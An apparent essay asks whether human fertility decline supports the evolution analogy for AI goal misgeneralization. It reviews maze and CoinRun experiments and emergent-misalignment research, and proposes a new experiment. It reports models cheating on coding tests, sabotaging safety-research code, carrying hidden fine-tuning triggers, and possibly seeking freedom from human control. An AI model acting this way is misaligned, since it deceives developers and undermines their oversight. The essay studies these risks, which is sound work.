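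In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the two versions on the Swedish group. They used records of 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala and followed all their registered descendants until 2009. People in the group averaged 1.7 children, while their parents had averaged 3.2. That comparison exaggerates the fall because the parents' average excludes anyone who was childless. Group members who had children averaged 2.3.

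Small families improved their descendants' position. People who grew up in families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower than those from families of one or two, even after Goodman and colleagues allowed for the parents' social class. Their incomes were 0.21 standard deviations lower. Small families helped most in the higher classes, and some of the educational advantage remained among the group's grandchildren.

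The advantage never led to more descendants. To estimate each person's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues added up the future children expected for each of that person's living descendants, weighted by the descendant's relatedness to the person. For example, a granddaughter expected to have 1.6 more children adds a quarter of that number, or 0.4. Estimated fitness rose with number of children in almost a straight line, with a correlation of 0.84 and no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. If having fewer children had increased long-term fitness, fitness would have been highest for people with a moderate number of children.

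This is strong evidence against the optimistic version, at least for Sweden. Data from a peaceful century in a country with a generous welfare state can't rule out that small, wealthy families would do better in a famine. But Colleran reports that theorists have found it extremely difficult to build a model in which lineages that have few children, and have them late, outlast lineages that have many early.

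Kaplan's version fits both the data and the evolution analogy, because it describes a motive that used to correlate with fitness and no longer does. These parents were trying to do well by their children, and by most people's standards they succeeded. The usual story about contraception involves a different motive, avoiding the consequences of sex.

### Customs that spread

A third explanation is that people copy small families from one another. The European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale started at Princeton in 1963, collected figures for several hundred provinces. The researchers expected fertility to fall once a province reached a certain level of wealth, schooling or child survival, but found no such level. Fertility began to fall between 1890 and 1920 in more than half the provinces outside France, rich and poor alike, and provinces that shared a language or religion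 tended to begin together. In Belgium, the decline started earlier in French-speaking villages than in nearby Dutch-speaking ones. Economists have since objected that provinces are too large to reveal the effect of local wages and prices, so the project may have underrated economic causes.

Brazil provides a sharper test because the television network Globo, famous for its soap operas, reached different parts of the country at different times between the 1960s and the 1990s. In the soap operas, 72 percent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children, and most of the others had one. In 2012 Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea reported that after the signal arrived in an area, women became about 5 percent less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Brazilian fertility fell by more than half over the same decades, so the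 soap operas can explain only a small part of the decline, but the finding shows that people's idea of a normal family can change even when their income doesn't.

Like celibacy, a custom of having few children has to spread to other people's children. Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, quotes Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's 1981 point that it has to spread faster than large families pass on the old habit. Colleran describes a model by Kendal and colleagues in which the custom can do this despite strong natural selection against it, as long as people learn mainly from their peers and don't cling to the old norm. Schooling helps because it puts young people in contact with teachers and classmates whose values differ from their parents'.

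These models usually start with high-status people already having fewer children, and explain why others imitate them. As Colleran says, they don't explain why high-status people began having fewer children. Investment in children may explain that better, and imitation may explain how small families then spread to people who gained less from them.

Recent figures suggest that imitation, or something like it, now matters more. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the fall in fertility has been largest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. In Sweden the benefits of a small family were greatest in the higher classes, so we would not expect this pattern from investment alone. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think none of the usual explanations can account for it. They suggest that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier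 to have none. This seems plausible, but we still need to know which features of modern life are responsible.

### An environment that people built

Each of these explanations depends on surroundings that people made. They built sewers and hospitals partly to keep their children alive, and schools partly to help their children succeed. Once nearly every child survived, parents needed fewer births to be sure of an heir. Each child also cost more to raise once success depended on a long education. Colleran warns against treating schools and labour markets as external conditions that parents simply respond to, because these institutions change along with people's values.

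This is niche construction, and it can reinforce itself. When one family pays for extra tuition, other children find it harder to compete without it, so their parents have a reason to spend more on each child too. Trees compete in a similar way when they grow trunks and shade their neighbours, and the winners leave more offspring than the bushes around them. The families that win this competition gain status and imitators rather than more offspring.

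People's evolved motives caused much of the change in their surroundings that led to lower fertility. Love for their children helped produce a world in which people have fewer of them, although hardly anyone set out to lower the birth rate. Someone who knew exactly what prehistoric people wanted, but assumed their surroundings would never change, would not have predicted the decline.

Some of these wants are also learned, like a monk's. A woman in São Paulo may want a small family because the women she admires on television have small ones.

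### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

Some critics of the analogy accept the figures but deny that any goal has failed. They point out that a desire for sex was never enough to produce adults, because a baby needs years of care. Selection must therefore also have favoured wanting children, and most people still want them. In 2022 Zachary Neal and Jennifer Watling Neal found that about 22 percent of adults in Michigan neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78 percent either had children or wanted them.

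The critics argue that selection gave people many desires and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Foragers who must carry their infants from camp to camp want few children, while farmers who can put a six-year-old to work want many. A couple in Seoul who stop at one child may be weighing the same desires in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to the attitudes of foragers.

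This explains why hardly anyone with a small family feels any conflict with human nature. But forager populations that lasted must have raised about enough children to replace themselves over the long run. If the same way of weighing desires now leads South Koreans to have less than half as many children as they need to replace themselves, that way of weighing desires no longer produces the result it was selected for, however closely people follow it.

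Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* looks at the species instead of the individual. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, so he thinks it means little that some humans don't. Going by total numbers, he estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to stop species from reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out, such as dinosaur cities. The lack of ruins is weak evidence against such a tendency, since there would also be none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build them.

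A commenter objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. As with the trees, a variant can spread through a whole species even if it leaves everyone with fewer offspring and the species then dies out. Cannell replied that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect his conclusion.

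Falling fertility does affect the conclusion if the measure is what people could have achieved. This measure is central to *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between Cannell and a writer who goes by TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre makes the same point about sperm donation as Yudkowsky and Soares, and adds that many couples avoid pregnancy although they could easily raise a child. Cannell answers that a few men have gone to great lengths to father children by donation, and some have even committed crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts these as real examples but thinks they are very rare, and doesn't count a rich man with a dozen children as another, because he could have had far more if he had tried.

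TekhneMakre also argues that the human population is a by-product. Technology gives people power to pursue whatever they want, and for a time that power also increased their numbers. To learn what people want, we should look at what they do when they are freest to choose. This seems the better argument, because people in the countries with the most wealth and choice have mostly chosen to have fewer children. But it doesn't fully answer Cannell's case. Human numbers grew largely because fewer children died, and parents' wish to keep their children alive is the sort of motive that selection favoured.

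By the end, TekhneMakre had given up the phrase "misaligned with evolution", reasoning that evolution doesn't plan and so has no goals to be misaligned with. This left the weak version of the analogy, which low fertility supports well.

Cannell finds the human case encouraging for AI only if there are many AI systems, because he expects their individual departures from human goals to cancel out. He compares a single system that takes over the world to a medieval person who suddenly gains magical powers. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still do well by inclusive fitness at 50 to 90 percent, and calls the remaining risk high.

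Fertility is a poor example of that last idea. Averaging cancels out differences in opposite directions, such as one couple's wish for five children and another's for none, but not a change that nearly everyone shares. Billions of people made their own decisions about having children, and the average still fell. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick fitted separate trends to 236 countries and found that 219 were downward and none was levelling off.

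Another argument that humans haven't failed by evolution's standard defines natural selection broadly, as favouring whatever lasts, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. Humans may one day spread to other stars, so they could turn out to be extremely good at lasting. But survival helps with almost any goal. People who cared only about music would still want to survive, so our wish to survive doesn't show that we adopted the criterion that shaped us. Applied to AI, the argument would suggest that AI systems will be good at lasting, but not that they will do what their developers wanted.

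### Will selection bring large families back?

Cannell thinks the problem would correct itself, because if most people's motives stopped leading to children, the genes of those who still had large families would become more common. Collins and Page (2018) estimate this effect in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. According to Hanson's summary in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, if the heritability of fertility is 0.3, the world fertility rate starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 by 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability.

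Fisher's theorem lets us estimate how quickly selection could raise fertility. In an invented example, people average 1.5 children with a standard deviation of 1.2, and genes account for a tenth of the variance. The variance divided by the square of the average is (1.2/1.5)², or 0.64. A tenth of this is 0.064, so selection raises fertility by 6.4 percent in one generation, from 1.5 to about 1.6. At that rate, fertility would take between five and six generations to return to the replacement level of 2.1.

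But the theorem covers only the part of the change that comes from selection. Between 1990 and 2024, roughly one generation, world fertility fell by 32 percent, five times the increase that selection would produce in this example. Culture could easily outweigh the genetic recovery for as long as it keeps lowering fertility. Which genes matter may also change. A variant that makes people careless with contraceptives would raise fertility where couples rely on a daily pill, but much less where they use an implant that lasts for years.

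So far the recovery hasn't come. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* interpreted an earlier rise in rich countries' fertility as the start of a return to above-replacement levels. Geruso and Spears explain why such rises can mislead. If every woman has two children but the average age at birth goes up by a year each decade, the annual rate will be only 1.8. It will return to 2 when the delay stops, even though nobody's family has changed size. They therefore look at how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Wherever that number has fallen low, it hasn't rebounded. South Korea's rise from 0.72 to 0.80 may be another change in timing.

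Customs can be inherited too, and some groups in low-fertility countries, such as the Amish, have kept having large families. Colleran describes two models, built by Martin Kolk and colleagues in 2014, of whether such groups eventually dominate the population. In these models, people with large families always come to dominate if children reliably take on their parents' preferences. But low fertility can last if children can pick up other preferences and society keeps inventing attractive ways of life that leave little room for children.

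A religious group's growth depends heavily on how many of its children stay. Suppose couples in the group have three children each, or 1.5 per parent. If 80 percent of the children keep the custom, the group grows by a fifth each generation, but if only 60 percent do, it shrinks by a tenth. Families would also have to stay large for the growth to continue. In surveys covering 48 mostly poorer countries, women born more recently had fewer children by the age of 30 in all but two. Africa is the only region still above replacement, and Pew Research Center reports that the UN expects its fertility rate to fall from 4.0 to 2.0 by 2100.

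Selection still acts on people. Goodman and colleagues note that studies consistently find selection in both sexes for having a first child earlier. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that gene variants associated with longer schooling had slowly become rarer in Iceland over the twentieth century, because people who carried more of them had fewer children. The average genetic score based on these variants fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, so a change of one standard deviation would take about a thousand years at that rate.

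### Would a late correction be any comfort?

If selection does eventually restore fertility, someone in the selector's place, such as a developer whose AI system has learned the wrong goal, could take some comfort from this. The correction doesn't require anyone to notice the problem or agree to a remedy, because the next generation will consist entirely of the children of people who had them, and people without children can't prevent that.

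But the correction would favour whatever happened to lead to more births at the time, such as starting a family at 22, being careless about contraception, or belonging to a strict religion. These would be new stand-ins for fitness rather than a goal of spreading one's genes, and they could fail in turn when conditions changed again. A developer who relied on the same kind of process would replace one imperfect goal with another.

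The delay also matters. Natural selection has no stake in the result, even over 200 years, but a developer does and would have to live with whatever the system did in the meantime. Retraining is much faster than selection, but it works only while developers still control the system.

People may not let natural selection continue for that long. TekhneMakre hopes to see DNA stop multiplying altogether, and says that others do too. If parents came to choose their children's genes, or if people lived indefinitely, those who now prefer small families could determine future family sizes before selection had time to replace them.

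## Do these corrections change what to expect of AI goals after deployment?

Low human fertility supports the weak version of the evolution analogy, but it is much poorer evidence about what AI systems will do after deployment. The biology that complicates the account of human evolution helps us predict this only if biologists have good evidence for it, AI training contains something similar, and including it changes what we expect a trained system to pursue.

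| Correction to the simple picture | Is the biology established? | Does AI training have a counterpart? | Does it change what to expect of AI goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection has no fixed target | Mostly. Average fitness can fall under selection, and the favoured traits change | Only partly, since developers write an objective down | It weakens the strong version of the analogy and leaves the weak one standing |
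| Organisms change their surroundings | Yes, but few cases show a lasting genetic effect | Yes, if a model's actions affect its later training | Yes. It adds a source of new conditions and a way for goals to change |
| Selection also acts between groups | The mathematics is sound, but biologists dispute its importance for humans | Not when a developer trains one model, but yes among competing models | Hardly. It affects which systems spread |
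| Parents pass on chemical marks and other effects | Yes in plants. In mammals, biologists dispute the marks | Loosely, in traits that pass between related models | Slightly |
| People inherit culture | Yes | Yes, in human text and in what models write for later models | Yes. A goal can come from outside the training objective |
| Development favours some forms over others | Yes, but biologists dispute how much this explains | Probably. Earlier training makes some goals easier to learn | Perhaps. Training one trait may alter others |

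The last two columns are mostly inferences from the biology, because alignment writers rarely discuss these theories by name. Competition between groups is the easiest case, because it affects which systems people keep and could do so without changing any system's goals.

Niche construction can affect AI in two ways. An agent may have to act in conditions it created, and later training in those conditions may change its goals. The analogy between human evolution and AI training covers only the first. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls coding agents niche constructors because they reshape the code they will later work on. But their weights stay the same unless a developer then trains on that code or on how well the agents did with it.

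Evolution has no fixed target, and AI training does not have a fully fixed one either. A language model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to succeed at many kinds of task. Each stage may have a fixed formula, but the behaviour it favours changes from one stage to the next, as it did for the moths. One difference from evolution is that developers choose the stages.

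Culture could make the outlook for AI better or worse, since models may learn ordinary human decency from text, or the bad behaviour of fictional machines. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) lists culture as one thing that confuses the comparison, and suggests imagining that evolution selected whole brains that already had all the relevant concepts. Some people with such brains would value spreading their genes for its own sake, some would just want lots of children, and some would have children only to gain power for another cause later. If all three groups had equally large families, selection couldn't favour one over another, so the basic problem remains even without culture.

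The premise that natural selection shaped our ancestors still holds, but selection acted through many traits whose usefulness varied, so the claim that it shaped them "for inclusive fitness" needs qualification. People do pursue goals other than inclusive fitness, including some they learned from one another. Their surroundings did change, largely because people changed them. The corrections most weaken the premise that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, since developers choose the data, adjust every weight directly and can stop when they see trouble. The corrections strengthen the premise that AI systems will meet new conditions, because the systems will create some of those conditions. The revised premises support the conclusion that learned goals *may* differ from the training objective, but they don't make a large difference likely.

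People who accept all of this can still disagree about where it leaves the analogy.

### No target, no miss

If selection never had a fixed objective, people can't have failed to meet it, and they still want most of what selection favoured. On this view, we should compare a trained system with the behaviour that training reinforced rather than with the formula that produced the scores.

Some critics of the analogy apply this even to experiments that seem to count against them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The critics reply that the agent behaved very consistently, since it had gone to the upper right throughout training, and that this looks like a failure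 only to someone thinking of the reward.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects trained systems to end up with random goals, but another of the maze experiments shows its limits. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training fitted both choices equally well. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, but nobody could have known this just from what training had reinforced. A developer who wanted an agent that sought lines of any colour would have ended up with the wrong one.

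### New conditions of the agent's own making

The opposite view is that the corrections make the analogy more worrying. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* calls the growth of human knowledge and options a "massive self-generated distribution shift". Our ancestors couldn't choose ice cream, video games or hormonal birth control. Nobody from outside supplied these options; people came up with ideas, kept the ones that seemed to work, and built on those. Byrnes puts particular weight on the ability to judge which ideas to keep. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell whether an idea makes sense without a computer to check it, and they get better at this with practice. An AI system with the same ability could move far beyond its training data without anyone giving it more data.

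Unlike a change in the weather, which may help or hinder a system, this kind of shift also has a direction, because a capable system will tend to bring about conditions in which it can better achieve its goals. For a system with the wrong goal, those conditions might include freedom from human control. This is hard to test in advance, because giving a system a little freedom at a time can't show what it would do with much more.

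The maze system that seeks red things goes wrong only when somebody else has put a red object in the maze. If it had a pot of red paint, it could turn every maze into one where its goal conflicts with its developer's. Even the system that seeks doors might cause trouble if it had a saw, since the developer presumably wanted it to leave the building, not cut more doors.

Engineers already worry about less dramatic versions of this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that distribution shift is especially difficult for agents because their actions can change the environment and create feedback loops. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes how one misleading tool result enters an agent's history and affects every later decision. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of misreading something at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. These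 are mostly failures of ability, which can happen even when an agent has the right goals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is closer to the worry about goals. It reports that a long-running model took kinds of unwanted actions that pre-release tests had missed.

Still, self-caused shift isn't necessarily worse than any other. People used their power over their surroundings to keep warm, which preserved the link between wanting warmth and keeping babies alive. A system with good goals might likewise use its abilities to stay in familiar conditions, or to ask for help when it leaves them. Greater power over the surroundings seems to magnify any errors already in a system's goals, but we don't know how large those errors are.

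### An argument that doesn't need evolution

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the argument without any biology. If you adjust a system with very many parts until its loss is low, you still don't know how it achieves the low loss, so you can't infer much about what it will do in new conditions without studying it further. If this is the underlying argument, then human evolution is only an example of it, and correcting the example doesn't change the argument.

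AI researchers increasingly describe the problem this way. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives two reasons why the final stages of training may fail to align a model. Training may cover too few of the situations the model will encounter, or the model may learn the wrong motives even for the situations covered, because the data fit several motives. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat alignment as the question of whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet requirements it hasn't encountered. They propose replacing a single objective with many specific requirements, and work out how much independent testing is needed to show that a system meets them.

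If a system fails 1 percent of the requirements in a large collection, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 picked at random. So if a system passes all 300, we can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. But this holds only for requirements from the same collection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that it remains an open problem to choose requirements that capture what people want, and to know when learning will extend to requirements that nobody included.

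I think this is the most defensible form of the argument, but also the least informative. Even if we know that training leaves a question open, we can't tell whether the answer will be good or bad, or how often it will be each.

### Evidence from AI itself

Pope would rather test AI methods directly than rely on analogies. He compares evolution to a car company, run by clowns, that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but that gives a company with ordinary hubcaps no reason to expect the same. He lists eight ways of aligning models and eleven advances that made models more capable, and suggests picking one from each list and checking whether the advance undermines the alignment method. There are 88 such pairs, and he expects ordinary engineering to fix most of the problems these tests reveal.

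Pope is right that a direct test should outweigh a comparison with apes. But the analogy has helped researchers decide what to test. Langosco and colleagues based one of their mazes on an idea from Evan Hubinger, and they mention people's fondness for food and love when explaining why agents might learn stand-ins for their intended goals.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin's position still had some effect on its behaviour.

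In another game, agents earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were valuable. When levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys gained them nothing. This is a little like parents pursuing status for their children although nearly all children now survive anyway.

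Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of a level could handle coins anywhere in it. The mouse, however, kept relying on the cheese's location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. All these agents were small networks trained only on their games, so, unlike a language model, they had no information about what people wanted.

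### Bad habits that spread

Language models can go wrong in a quite different way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code that users hadn't asked for, without warning the users. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open-ended questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

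In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that broad misbehavior can arise without anyone writing bad examples to produce it. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways at about the same time. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases.

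Preventing the cheating also prevented the model's other misbehaviour, and more varied safety training helped. The strangest remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model then cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This presumably works because the model no longer has to learn that it is the sort of assistant that breaks the rules, just as bluffing at poker, where it is allowed, doesn't turn people into liars.

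Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such remedies can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when they told it to format its answers as text inside a piece of Python code, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same formatting, the rate was still 22.3 percent when only a fifth of the training data was insecure code.

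In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip. Inoculation prompting left similar triggers behind, though fewer when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

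*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests that people could predict much of this in advance. Before fine-tuning, the study measured how far each test prompt lay from the bad examples in the model's internal representations. In all twelve settings tested, prompts farther from the bad examples were less likely to produce misaligned answers after fine-tuning. The tendency for more open-ended questions to lie closer to the bad examples wasn't clear for insecure code, so the explanation may be incomplete there.

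In the evolution analogy, motives that work in familiar conditions fail in unfamiliar ones. In these experiments, behaviour was worst in situations similar to the training data and improved as situations became less similar. This is unsurprising, because the training data were themselves bad. But a developer who looks for trouble only in unfamiliar situations may miss the worst behaviour.

### Good habits that spread

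If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow beginning, perhaps good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They produced conversations that call for fifteen traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields, such as medicine and law. They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data and the other on a mix of 95 percent ordinary data and 5 percent new conversations.

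The second model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the 5 percent came entirely from conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. On coding tasks that couldn't be completed honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a big improvement but still a poor score.

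Several checks make these results more convincing. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the topics alone can't explain the gains. The improved model refused more requests on the alignment tests (23.9 percent against 13.2 percent), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they excluded cases in which either model refused. It also did better on 14 of the 16 tests based on real users' data, though the average gain there was only 3.6 points. That smaller gain is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

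The good behaviour also seemed to last. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's scores on three broader tests fell by an average of about 0.10, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection.

There are other reasons for caution. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested a related method, which trains a model on documents about good behaviour before the final stage of training. The method was less effective when the documents only described the behaviour and no part of training gave direct examples of it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that we don't know how much a model's alignment changes once it can act and use tools, and most of these tests still consist of questions and answers.

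### What did each version predict?

The table compares the simple analogy with a version that includes the biological corrections. The entries for the corrected version are reconstructions, and it is easier to predict a result after seeing it.

| Finding | Simple analogy | Corrected analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents learn a stand-in for the intended goal | Predicted | Predicted |
| A few varied training levels largely fix this in CoinRun | Not predicted | Predicted, because the trainer builds the environment |
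| Long-running agents fail in ways that earlier tests missed | Partly predicted | Predicted, because agents create new conditions |
| Narrow bad training produces broad misbehaviour | Not predicted | Not predicted, but has a biological parallel |
| Permission to cheat prevents much of the spread | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Good behaviour in one field carries over to others | Strong version suggests otherwise | Not predicted |

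The simple analogy deserves credit for the first row, because in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described a maze system that pursues the wrong thing, before Langosco and colleagues built one. The corrected analogy does better on the next two rows, though people who compare AI training with dog breeding could have predicted the second without the newer biology.

The biological parallel for emergent misalignment is the tame fox, whose curly tail and white patches came along with its tameness. Similarly, the parts of a network that produce insecure code may also help produce other kinds of malice, so that training one strengthens the rest. This explanation fits the good results as well as the bad. But biologists couldn't have predicted which traits go together in a language model. That probably depends on human writing, where people who deceive their customers are often unpleasant in other ways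 too.

Permission has no counterpart in natural selection, because the spread of a gene variant doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The nearest comparison is human upbringing, where children learn different things from a prank their parents allow than from one their parents don't allow.

### A test of outside and self-caused shift

None of these experiments shows whether shift is especially dangerous when the model causes it. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and Dubiński and colleagues wrote the prompts about fishing. A better experiment would test the same trained model on changes it caused and on equally large changes it didn't cause.

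*Equal size* needs a definition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a useful one for games. It describes a shift by how much the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a stand-in rises between training and use, which might be from 2 percent to 60 percent. The changes should also be of the same kind. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes, among others, changes to where an agent starts, to how its world behaves and to what it can observe. Comparing an agent that had repainted its maze with one whose ability to see the maze had changed would be unfair.

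A network with fixed weights and no memory will respond to a red maze the same way no matter who painted it. A shift that the agent causes can therefore matter only if the agent remembers what it did, or if it makes different changes from those that would otherwise happen. Separating these two effects requires three groups of mazes.

| Mazes | Who changes them | What the tested model remembers |
|---|---|---|
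| Own | The model itself | Making the changes |
| Inherited | Another copy of the model | Nothing |
| Random | A program that makes random changes of the same kind | Nothing |

The experimenter would first let the model change its own mazes and then record how many become distinguishing mazes. Another copy of the model, with no memory of those mazes, would then enter them. For the last group, the program would keep making changes until the share of distinguishing mazes matched the first group's. In every group, the experimenter would count how often the model pursues the intended goal, how often it competently pursues something else, and how often it gets stuck.

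If only the size of the shift matters, as the simple analogy seems to imply, the model should do about equally well in all three groups. If capable agents steer towards conditions where their goals go wrong, it should pursue the intended goal less often in its own and the inherited mazes than in the random ones. It might instead do better there if it tends to keep its surroundings familiar, as earthworms do. A difference between its own and the inherited mazes would have to come from memory. About 290 mazes in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent, but the experimenter should repeat everything with several separately trained models, because any one model may be unusual.

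Matching the shifts by size would hide the important possibility that capable agents cause much larger shifts than they would otherwise encounter. The first step measures this, so its result is worth reporting separately and comparing between weaker and stronger models.

The same design would work for a coding agent. One copy could maintain a project for several weeks, a second could take over that project without notes, and a third could work on a project that other programmers had altered just as heavily. The researchers would include tasks where passing the tests and doing what the user wanted require different code, and see which kind each copy wrote.

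The weights have stayed fixed so far, so the experiment could reveal a bad goal but not create one. To test niche construction in the biologists' full sense, researchers would next train each copy on its own group's data and return all the copies to the original mazes. If the copies trained in mazes of their own making then went for the door less often than those trained in the random mazes, the agents' changes to their mazes would have altered the goals they learned.
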